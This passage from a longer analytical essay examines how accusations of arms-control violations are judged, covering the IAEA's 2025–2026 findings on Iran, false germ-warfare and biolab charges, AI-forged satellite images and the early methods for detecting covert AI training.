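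An inspection could help, but the treaty's inspection rules apply only once it is in force. The xenon gas that inspectors would normally look for decayed long ago, although drilling into the right cavity might still turn up longer-lived radioactive debris. The United States announced that it set off conventional explosives underground on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the charge against China. The experiment may help analysts interpret future signals, and perhaps old recordings too.

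### Persuading allies and choosing a response

Allies are easier to persuade when they can check a claim themselves. Dutch intelligence supported the American case on the 9M729, whereas British laboratory tests weakened the American case on yellow rain. A government that wants its allies' support therefore has to give them something they can test, and accept that their findings may weaken its case. Given a date, a time and a magnitude, NORSAR could find the signal from Lop Nur, but those details did not establish what caused it.

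Governments outside the accuser's alliances may also matter, and some have less reason to believe the accuser. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How China uses the Non-Aligned Movement to avoid nuclear accountability* (2026) argues that China escapes scrutiny by presenting itself as a supporter of disarmament to the movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. China can win these countries over more easily when its accuser plans to leave the treaty or resume testing.

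Even allies who accept the evidence must judge whether the benefits of a response outweigh its drawbacks, which depends partly on whether the violation is militarily significant. According to the National Academies study, secret tests below 100 tons would be useful mainly for checking warhead safety and developing simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. If a tremor could have come from either kind of test, governments have little basis for deciding how strongly to react.

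Rodgers and Bermudez argue that if the United States matched a Chinese test with its own, it would help its rivals more than itself, because it already has data from 1,054 tests and its rivals have more to learn. They suggest instead that the United States, Russia and China let one another visit their test sites. Such visits probably could not establish what happened in June 2020, but they could make the next suspicious tremor easier to interpret, as the joint experiment of 1988 did for Soviet tests. China could also agree to them without admitting anything.

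## What followed the 2025 noncompliance finding against Iran?

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations, and early the next day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The finding was about old uranium that Iran had not explained, whereas Israel claimed that Iran was taking steps towards a bomb. Ever since, Iran has accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack.

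### Uranium at undeclared sites

In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found particles of processed uranium. They also investigated three other places that Iran had never declared: Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. Iran maintained that it had declared everything it was required to.

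In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked the agency for a comprehensive report, which it completed on 31 May 2025. The Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), repeats the report's main conclusions. The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It also concluded that Iran had kept leftover nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved it to an unknown place. Some uranium was also missing from the accounts of a laboratory that had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. The agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing material, mixed it with declared material or kept it hidden.

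The agency did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the May report found "no credible indications" of a continuing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme. But the agency also said it could not assure that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. Inspectors may find no sign of a secret programme and still be unable to rule one out. Finding no sign also became less reassuring after February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which ended inspectors' short-notice visits to undeclared places.

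### Whether Iran was building a bomb

American intelligence agencies also thought that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

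Netanyahu disagreed when he announced the attack on 13 June. He said that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have one within a year, or even a few months. Israel did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check this. A few days later the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in a television interview that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. President Trump said that Gabbard was wrong, and she then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. This was about Iran's capability, so it did not contradict her judgement in March about what Iran had decided.

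Nobody disputed that Iran's capability was growing. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that just before the attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. The stock had grown by 32.3 kilograms in about four weeks. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the material further.

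An Israeli official could have accepted the American assessment and still wanted to attack, because Iran's leader could change his mind in a day and the remaining work might be hard to detect. That is an argument for attacking a capability, but it does not support Netanyahu's claim that a weapons programme existed.

### The finding of 12 June

The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, which found that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material constituted noncompliance. It separately found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, a weaker finding that paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement allows. Neither finding required the Board to decide whether Iran wanted a bomb.

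The Arms Control Association agreed that Iran had clearly violated its obligations, but before the vote it argued against pressing a resolution while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating. It expected Iran to respond by expanding its nuclear work or reducing cooperation. A year later, the sponsors defended their timing in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They said the Board had deliberated for years and had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council to give Iran time to change course.

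Iran responded by expanding its programme. On the day of the vote it told the IAEA that it would install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow, the mountain plant exposed in 2009, and open a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit the Isfahan plant on 13 June but cancelled when Israel attacked. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

### Did the finding lead to the strikes?

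Iran accused the IAEA of "effectively paving the way" for the attack, as the newspaper Iran Daily put it, with the May report and the Board's action. The timing makes the accusation understandable, but Israel had begun preparing the attack long before either. Netanyahu said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally wanted to strike at the end of April. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that Israel had planned to attack in May and that Trump had declined to support it. The operation also used drones that Israeli agents had smuggled into Iran over a long period.

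The finding therefore did not cause the decision to attack, but whether it affected the date is less clear. Trump had given Iran 60 days to reach a deal, and by his count that deadline fell on 12 June, the same day as the finding. The attack on 13 June is consistent with Israel having waited for the finding, the deadline, or both.

The resolution supported a diplomatic solution, "including the talks between the United States and Iran", and did not authorise force. It may still have made the attack easier to justify, since a government that wanted to bomb Iran could now cite an official finding of noncompliance. The United States had helped write the resolution and bombed three Iranian nuclear sites ten days later, so Iran had reason to doubt that all the sponsors wanted diplomacy.

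Al-Manar, a Lebanese channel run by Iran's ally Hezbollah, extends the accusation to the second war in *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, claiming that the agency issued unfounded warnings before each attack. The IAEA did report on Iran on 27 February 2026, the day before that war began, but the report was due anyway because the Board had asked for one before each of its regular quarterly meetings. In it, the agency also said that successful American talks with Iran would help inspections, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

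### From the first war to the second

The first war lasted until 24 June 2025. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month because staying was too dangerous. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency, which replied that no state could suspend a safeguards agreement.

On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already started the process of restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted. Under the deal, no country could veto this process. Once a participant complained, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member that wanted them back could block that vote. The sanctions returned in late September, but Russia and China refused to recognise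 their return.

In November 2025 the Board passed another resolution, which asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium stockpile. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". That month Grossi attended two rounds of indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva to advise on verification, the second on 26 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

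The new war damaged buildings at the Natanz enrichment site and a heavy water plant at Khondab. A strike also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. Even so, inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June 2026 with Iran's cooperation.

### Reporting Iran to the Security Council

The Board voted on Iran's noncompliance in June 2025 and twice more in 2026:

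| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in noncompliance but postponed reporting it | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all three resolutions. Burkina Faso joined them in 2025, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), and Niger did in 2026. Part of the Board's membership changes every year, so the rise from 19 votes to 21 need not mean that any government changed its mind.

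The IAEA's June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), "recalls" the Board's 2025 finding of noncompliance, regrets that Iran has not remedied it, and adds inspectors' lack of access to the bombed sites as a further failure. It makes no new finding of noncompliance, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) states that the Board made one that month because Iran had kept inspectors out of those sites. In their speech, the resolution's sponsors also dated the Board's determination to "one year ago".

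Iranian Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi complained that Iran's accusers had bombed the sites, disrupted inspections and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'*. This is a serious answer to the complaint about access, but it doesn't address the finding of noncompliance, which the Board made before the bombing began and based on conduct going back to 2019.

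Iran also called the Board's findings "ultra vires", meaning beyond its legal powers (Mehr News' *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions"*). In September, Russia and China joined Iran in saying that the report to the Security Council had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. The legal objection is weak because Article XII.C of the agency's Statute requires the Board to report noncompliance that it finds. The sponsors said they acted to show that safeguards obligations were not optional.

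The report was the first on Iran in 20 years. After the previous one, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and then imposed sanctions. This time Russia and China could veto any new measure, and the old sanctions had already returned. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that, at a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi appealed to Iran for immediate access.

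### Whether the attacks were legal

The UN Charter prohibits the use of force unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. The Council had not authorised force against Iran, so Israel and the United States had to justify their attacks as self-defence. Israel called its attack pre-emptive, and the United States told the Council in June 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

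Some lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack on it is imminent. Israel could argue that Iran had already fired missiles at it in 2024, and that waiting for a finished weapon would leave no time to respond. But Iran had no nuclear weapon, and American intelligence agencies thought it had not decided to build one. If a state could treat the possibility of such a decision as an imminent attack, it could lawfully attack any hostile country that enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association calls the 2025 strikes illegal. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor.

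On 13 June 2025, Grossi reminded the Board of IAEA resolutions that treat an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of international law. An attacker can reply that Iran's facilities were not peaceful, and the agency had just said it could not give an assurance that they were. But a lack of assurance does not prove a military purpose, and in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice did not accept merely suggestive evidence as grounds for self-defence.

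### What inspectors no longer know

Inspectors were at Fordow three days before the first strikes, and at the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz two days before. The agency's report of June 2026, which has the same title as the resolution passed that month, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), shows how much less it could see a year later:

| | Before the strikes of June 2025 | By June 2026 |
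|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Inspectors had visited within the previous three weeks | No access since the strikes |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | IAEA estimated 440.9 kg and had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and location unknown |
| New plant at Isfahan | Iran had just announced it | Exact location unknown |
| Manufacture of centrifuges | No access since February 2021 | Still no access |
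| Bushehr power station | Inspectors had access | Inspectors had access |

The bombing caused only part of this loss. Iran had stopped inspectors from monitoring centrifuge manufacturing four years earlier and had removed the agency's cameras in 2022. After the war, it could have told the agency what had happened to its uranium but did not.

The 440.9 kilograms that news reports often give as Iran's current stockpile is an estimate for 13 June 2025. Iran told Grossi that day that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials, so it may have moved some of them. Some may also be buried or destroyed. Even if Iran let inspectors back in, they might not be able to account for everything. If Iran showed them 380 kilograms and said the rest was under rubble, the missing 61 kilograms would be enough for more than one bomb, and the inspectors would face the same kind of problem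 as with the weapons that Iraq destroyed without witnesses.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran could no longer race for a bomb at those plants, as it could have in early June 2025. But enriched uranium takes up little space, and Iran might also have centrifuges that the agency never counted. The attacks therefore made an open breakout harder, but they also made a secret one harder to detect. In June 2026, after three months of a second war meant to stop Iran from getting a bomb, the agency's assessment had hardly changed, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change*.

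### Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 that Iran had not suspended its obligations, and that the war made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible". In November, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) relayed an NBC News report that American and Iranian forces were still exchanging limited strikes, most of them unannounced. However, the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November that Grossi saw no current technical reason why inspectors could not reach the sites. Danger also doesn't explain why Iran withheld written information about the uranium, which it could have provided without anyone visiting the sites.

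Iran's mission in Vienna also claimed in November that attackers could use what inspectors learned to choose targets, according to The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026). That reason applies to written information too. The editorial argues that openness is the best protection against attack and that Iran's refusal "only confirms" that it has something to hide. But inspectors were visiting Fordow and Natanz regularly in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed both. A government that had moved its uranium would have a strong reason to keep the new location secret whether it wanted only to protect the uranium from bombs or to make a weapon from it.

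Iran's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would have been before the war. Its failure for years to credibly explain the uranium traces is better evidence that it was hiding something, because nobody had yet bombed its enrichment plants. But it may have been hiding a programme that ended two decades ago.

In a joint statement that November, Iran, Russia and China said that inspections could resume fully only after the attacks ended and Iran received credible assurances against further attacks or threats. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). The deadlock continued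 in early December.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Without inspections, governments have gone back to interpreting satellite images. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. Iran might have been removing the uranium, or repairing and protecting the tunnels. The agency asked to check, and Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal military attack.

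Israel claims that Iran has moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, another underground site near Natanz. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, examined six years of images and found more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than ever before. It also saw signs of continuing construction, which suggested the site was not yet ready to enrich uranium. But it said its analysis could "neither refute nor substantiate" the Israeli claim. Trump has threatened for months to bomb the site.

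## How are accusations used as weapons against arms control?

Israel may sincerely believe, rightly or wrongly, that Iran has moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain. Other governments have knowingly made false accusations, or made true ones mainly because it suited them. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the accuser as well as the accused.

### What the accuser knew

An honest accusation can still be wrong, as the American accusation about the 1997 Kara Sea tremor was. Signs that an accuser is honest include private records that match its public claims and a change of position when better evidence arrives.

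A government can also use a true accusation selectively. It might publicise a rival's violation while ignoring an ally's, or revive an old complaint when it wants to leave a treaty. Proof that the violation happened does not show whether the government used it selectively. Useful evidence for that includes how the same government treated similar cases, or drafts of its reports that show what officials added and removed.

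Calling an accusation a lie requires evidence of what the accuser knew at the time, such as an internal admission or an order to fake samples. A false charge and an obvious motive are not enough, because a suspicious government can fool itself, or may never have tried to find out whether its charge was true. Internal records often stay secret for decades, so outsiders can sometimes show that a charge was false but not that the accuser lied.

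### Germ warfare in Korea

During the Korean War, North Korea's foreign minister claimed that the United States had used biological weapons in the winter of 1950–51. In early 1952, North Korea, China and the Soviet Union began a much larger campaign of such accusations. Leitenberg (2019), an American specialist on biological weapons, writes that the campaign resonated widely in other countries. The United States repeatedly denied the accusations.

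In 1998 a Japanese newspaper published twelve Soviet documents about the affair, most of them from the months after Stalin's death in 1953. The Soviet leadership wrote in a message to Mao Zedong dated 2 May 1953, quoted by the Wilson Center, that it had been "misled" and that the accusations were "fictitious". But the Cold War International History Project, which published the documents in English, cautioned that somebody had copied them by hand in a Moscow archive and typed them up, and that nobody had checked them against the originals.

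Endicott and Hagerman, in *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, pointed out that Leitenberg had softened his first conclusions and accepted that some questions remained open. In *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era `Documents'*, they objected that the source was unidentified and that the documents mainly concerned a power struggle among Soviet leaders. The objection is reasonable because officials competing to succeed Stalin could gain by blaming a rival for faking evidence.

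Leitenberg's *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (2016) discusses later evidence from a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the health division of the Chinese army in Korea. Wu called the affair a "false alarm" and wrote that the Americans had not used biological weapons. The paper also includes two documents that, according to a summary, authenticate the Soviet documents. Some writers still defend the original charge. *On the Biological Warfare "Hoax" Thesis* stresses that the Wilson Center has generously supported Leitenberg's work, but that support would not explain why a senior Chinese medical officer reached the same conclusion as Leitenberg.

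The charge was very probably false, but it is less clear who lied, and when. The Soviet leaders claimed that others had deceived them, but they had an interest in saying so. Wu's phrase suggests an honest mistake, although Leitenberg thinks much of Wu's account points to deliberate fraud. Both could be true if officials first made a mistake and then faked evidence to support it.

### American money in Ukrainian laboratories

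The United States did fund biological laboratories in Ukraine. After the Soviet Union broke up, Washington paid to secure Soviet weapons and to give Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. In 2005 the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry agreed to work together to keep dangerous pathogens and expertise away from weapons makers.

On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia claimed to have found traces of a military biological programme, which it said Ukraine had hurriedly tried to erase. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, explains that Ukrainian scientists had destroyed pathogens on the advice of the World Health Organization, in case an attack released them. Russia also presented project papers as captured secrets, although many had been on public websites for years. In May its ambassador told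 the Security Council that Ukraine's laboratories posed a threat, and used this claim to justify the invasion.

A public health laboratory may hold dangerous pathogens, and its staff have good reason to destroy them as an army approaches, whether or not anyone is making weapons. Such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* lists more specific questions from Russia about an American patent that it thought could have military uses, pathogen collections that it considered irrelevant to Ukraine's common diseases, and a drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. Russia also argued that the Pentagon's funding itself violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

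### The consultative meeting

Russia took its claims to the Security Council three times before it sent the United States formal questions on 13 June 2022 and gave it ten days to reply. The United States replied on time that the attached documents were mostly unreadable, and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving legible copies. Russia rejected this response and on 29 June requested a formal consultative meeting, as the convention's parties are entitled to do. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted Ukraine.

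The meeting opened on 26 August and continued behind closed doors from 5 to 9 September. Eighty-nine parties and one signatory, Syria, took part. The United States and Ukraine answered the questions they had received, but according to Zanders the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. On the first day of the September session, the Russian delegation was already seeking co-sponsors for a statement deploring the meeting's outcome. Zanders advised the Belgian and EU delegations and relies partly on anonymous diplomats, but the governments' written statements are public.

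Lentzos read those statements and sorted the responses:

| Position | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Alleged that the United States and Ukraine had violated the convention | 1 (Russia) |
| Thought that Russia had raised questions the two countries should answer | 8 |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 |
| Supported the consultation process without taking sides | 12 |
| Published no view | 25 |

Even the eight sympathetic states did not explicitly allege a violation. But the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records only that the parties reached no consensus on the outcome. Any conclusion needed the agreement of both the accuser and the accused, so the meeting could not condemn or clear the United States and Ukraine. It did produce more than 70 working papers, so others could judge the questions and answers for themselves.

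### The Security Council vote

On 24 October Russia lodged the first complaint any state had made to the Security Council under the convention. It attached a draft resolution and a dossier of about 310 pages containing the same information it had presented in Geneva. The resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States, to investigate and report by 30 November.

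The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China supported the draft, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even without the three opposing votes. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), Mexico thought it unrealistic for a commission to finish in 28 days, and Norway objected that the accuser had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation. China replied that some of Russia's questions remained unanswered and that a fair investigation could settle them.

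The vote blocked Russia's commission, but it did not establish that no weapons work had taken place in the laboratories. UN disarmament officials knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but they had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Even a better-designed commission would have had difficulty investigating the laboratories in occupied territory, because Russia had controlled them for months and could have tampered with any evidence.

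Russia failed to persuade others, but the dispute continued. The convention's review conference that December produced no final declaration, partly because Russia would not let it mention the outcomes of the consultative meeting and the Council vote. In August 2023 Russia submitted more questions.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, released papers on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries (RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). The Russian state outlet RT announced that the papers confirmed Moscow's claims, with "details to follow" (*US publishes docs on dangerous Ukrainian biolabs*). But the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026) points out that the funding had never been secret. One of the released slides described a laboratory in Kharkiv as an "ongoing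 target for Russian disinformation", according to *Tulsi Gabbard Confirms What Had Been 'Russian Disinformation'* (Zuesse, 2026), a blog post that takes Russia's side.

Russia has not substantiated its charge. It was collecting support for a statement of disappointment before the meeting had finished hearing the answers, which suggests that it did not much care what they were. That is strong evidence of bad faith, but proving that Russian officials knew the charge was false would require internal records like those from 1953.

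### The "dirty bomb"

In late October 2022, while the Council was considering the laboratories, Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Russia's defence minister called his French, British and Turkish counterparts about it, according to the International Business Times' *IAEA Says No Evidence Of Ukraine Using 'Dirty Bomb' Against Russia*. On 27 October President Putin urged the IAEA to inspect Ukrainian nuclear facilities (Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*).

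Ukraine asked for inspections too, and within days IAEA inspectors visited the three sites Russia had named: a research institute in Kyiv, a uranium processing plant and a rocket factory in Dnipro. The IAEA (2022) reported on 3 November that the inspectors had unrestricted access and found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity or material, although laboratories still had to analyse environmental samples. On 17 November the agency's Board welcomed the finding that nothing at the three sites was related to dirty bombs (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *IAEA does not find evidence of 'dirty bombs' in Ukraine*, 2022). Russia rejected the inspectors' conclusion, according to the Jerusalem Post.

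The inspectors could not rule out a plan to build such a device somewhere else, perhaps with a radioactive source from a hospital. But Russia had made a specific claim about specific places, and the IAEA could check it in about a week because it had inspectors and Ukraine let them in. Six months of argument about the laboratories settled much less because there were no inspectors.

### American compliance reports

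American law requires the State Department to report to Congress every April on whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control commitments. The public version of the 2019 report was 12 pages long, down from 45 the year before, and concentrated on Iran. Five sources told Reuters that intelligence and State Department officials feared the report slanted assessments of Iran (Landay and Mohammed (2019), in *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report*). The United States had left the Iran nuclear deal a year earlier, and critics suspected that the administration was preparing a case for military action.

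Three Democratic committee chairmen demanded documents and a briefing, but the State Department missed their deadline of 23 May (Mohammed and Landay, 2019, *U.S. State Department misses deadline to explain Iran arms control report*). In August the department published a fuller report, which also covered Russia's banned missile and possible nuclear testing by Russia and China (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*). Other officials then made the opposite complaint, that aides to the secretary of state had weakened the sections on Iran by removing intercepted evidence of attempts to buy nuclear-related items (Rosen, 2019, *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence*).

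Critics also complain about what such reports leave out. The following year's report stated that the United States had complied with the INF Treaty throughout 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* says this appears technically correct but that the report omitted important context about how the treaty ended, including that both countries had suspended it. The department was also judging its own government, and it found that the government was meeting all its obligations (Kimball, in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

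The administration said that it was trying to stop Iran's "malign behaviour". Its defenders can add that the law requires the CIA to concur in the report, and that the Obama administration had accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with its missile years before the United States left the treaty. Washington can also leave a treaty without accusing anyone of violating it, as it did with the ABM Treaty.

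The evidence that officials presented findings selectively in 2019 is stronger than the evidence that they invented any. The critics pointed to tone, emphasis and omissions, but did not identify any finding that was made up. Their two sets of anonymous sources also disagreed about which way the Iran section had been slanted. Comparing the drafts with the classified assessments could settle that disagreement, and Congress had asked for documents.

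### What a false charge does

Making a false accusation takes little effort compared with the work it creates for everyone else. Russia began its 2022 campaign with press briefings and a post on Twitter. The United States and Ukraine spent months answering it, and the other parties spent eight meetings on it that they could have used to strengthen the convention.

A state can also use an accusation to excuse its own conduct. Russia used its claims about laboratories in Ukraine to help justify the war there, and NATO and the G7 warned that it might make such claims as a pretext for using chemical or biological weapons. A state that wants to leave a treaty could claim that the other side has already broken it.

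False charges also make later true ones less believable. Suppose a government accuses 80% of violators and 10% of innocent states. Its accusation then raises the probability of cheating from 5% to about 30%, as the indicator did in the earlier example. If the government starts accusing 40% of innocent states, the same accusation raises the probability to less than 10%. Audiences who cannot tell which accusers are careful may discount all of them, which benefits actual violators.

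Institutions may respond by demanding more evidence. After the 2022 vote, several Council members said a state that had failed to persuade a consultative meeting should bring new evidence before asking the Council to act. This requirement discourages repeated false charges, but it could also stop an honest accuser, because the accused state can always block consensus at the consultative meeting.

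### Tests of good faith

Outsiders can rarely read an accuser's internal records, but they can watch how it behaves. An accuser that wants to know the truth has reason to ask the accused state, offer evidence that others can check, and change its mind if the evidence goes against it. Four accusations illustrate how this works:

| Accusation | Asked the accused state before going public? | Offered something others could check? | Accepted an unwelcome result? |
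|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba against the United States over crop pests, 1996–97 | Yes, within days of finding the pests | Yes, a known flight and live insects | It rejected the American explanation but dropped the matter after an inconclusive meeting |
| United States against Russia over the Kara Sea tremor, 1997 | Yes | Yes, other countries had recorded the tremor | Yes, within three months |
| Russia against the United States and Ukraine over laboratories, 2022 | No | In part, since it published documents | No |
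| Russia against Ukraine over a dirty bomb, 2022 | No sign that it did | Yes, named sites | No |

Using the treaty's procedure is weak evidence on its own that an accuser is acting in good faith, because a dishonest accuser can use it for publicity, as Russia appears to have done. Sharing evidence is a better sign, but an honest government may withhold it to protect its sources and methods, as the United States did over Russia's missile.

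The response to correction is usually the most informative sign of whether an accuser is acting in good faith, because withdrawing a deliberately false charge defeats its purpose. But officials may also cling to a charge they sincerely believe, as the Americans probably did with "yellow rain". Refusing to withdraw a charge is therefore better evidence of bad faith when the accuser chose the test, as Putin did when he called for the IAEA to inspect.

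### Fabricated images

The IAEA quickly spotted the errors in the forged Niger papers, but AI tools now make convincing forgeries easier to produce. During the war with Iran in 2026, the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, published satellite images that appeared to show an American base before and after an attack. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles, according to DW. Buildings had changed shape in the "after" image, and AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026) reports that it contained a hidden watermark from Google's AI tools. The image also showed a base in Bahrain, although the newspaper had said the base was in Qatar.

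Iran had attacked the base in the picture, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. People who learn that the picture is fake may wrongly conclude that the attack never happened.

The New York Times found more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder. Some forgers instead edited real satellite images by hand to add damage, and one fake carried meaningless coordinates, AFP reported in Dawn. Tal Hagin, an analyst who studies such material, told PolitiFact (2026) that fakes were becoming harder for even experts to spot. Planet Labs, a large commercial satellite company, also delayed its detailed pictures of the Middle East by two weeks, which left outsiders with few genuine images to compare the fakes against (Hvylya, citing The Economist).

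These forgeries fooled social media users. A government with its own satellites would be harder to deceive, but many states that vote on an accusation have none. They cannot rely on watermarks either, since a forger can use a tool that does not add them. It is safer to get the original file from the satellite's operator and compare it with another company's image of the same place.

Forgery also weakens the method that analysts used at Al Kibar, where they matched interior photographs to satellite images. A forger could now generate an interior photograph to fit a public satellite image, so a match is convincing only if it includes details that a forger could not have known. A guilty government can also dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated, and an accuser that refuses to say where it got the picture will find that hard to refute.

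## What would evidence of covert AI training look like?

Training an AI model leaves no residue like the xenon that can leak from an underground nuclear test, or the particles of enriched uranium that survived the renovation of an Iranian workshop. Investigators would have to work from the chips, their electricity use, the people who run them, the operators' records and the finished model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state, such as satellites and customs data, from methods that need its permission or special rules for hardware. A government with only a suspicion would have to start with satellites and customs data, which reveal little about what the chips are doing.

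### Missing chips

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Monitors could start with TSMC's output, follow each batch to the buyers, and compare the totals with what inspectors find in data centres. A shortfall would mean that somebody has chips nobody can locate, though those chips might not be training anything or even be switched on.

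Chips also go missing for innocent reasons. They break, sit in warehouses as spares, or change hands without anyone updating the register. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, a 0.5% error in the register would amount to a million of them, enough for a very large secret project.

Inspectors could match chip serial numbers against sales records and ask the last known owner to produce the chips. An owner who had scrapped them would need proof. Without it, the chips would remain unaccounted for, like the weapons Iraq destroyed without witnesses.

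### Power, heat and satellite images

A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip once the surrounding equipment is included. If the chips run at 40% of capacity, clusters of different sizes would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues in these times:

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kilowatts | 5 years |
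| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 4 weeks |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 7 hours |

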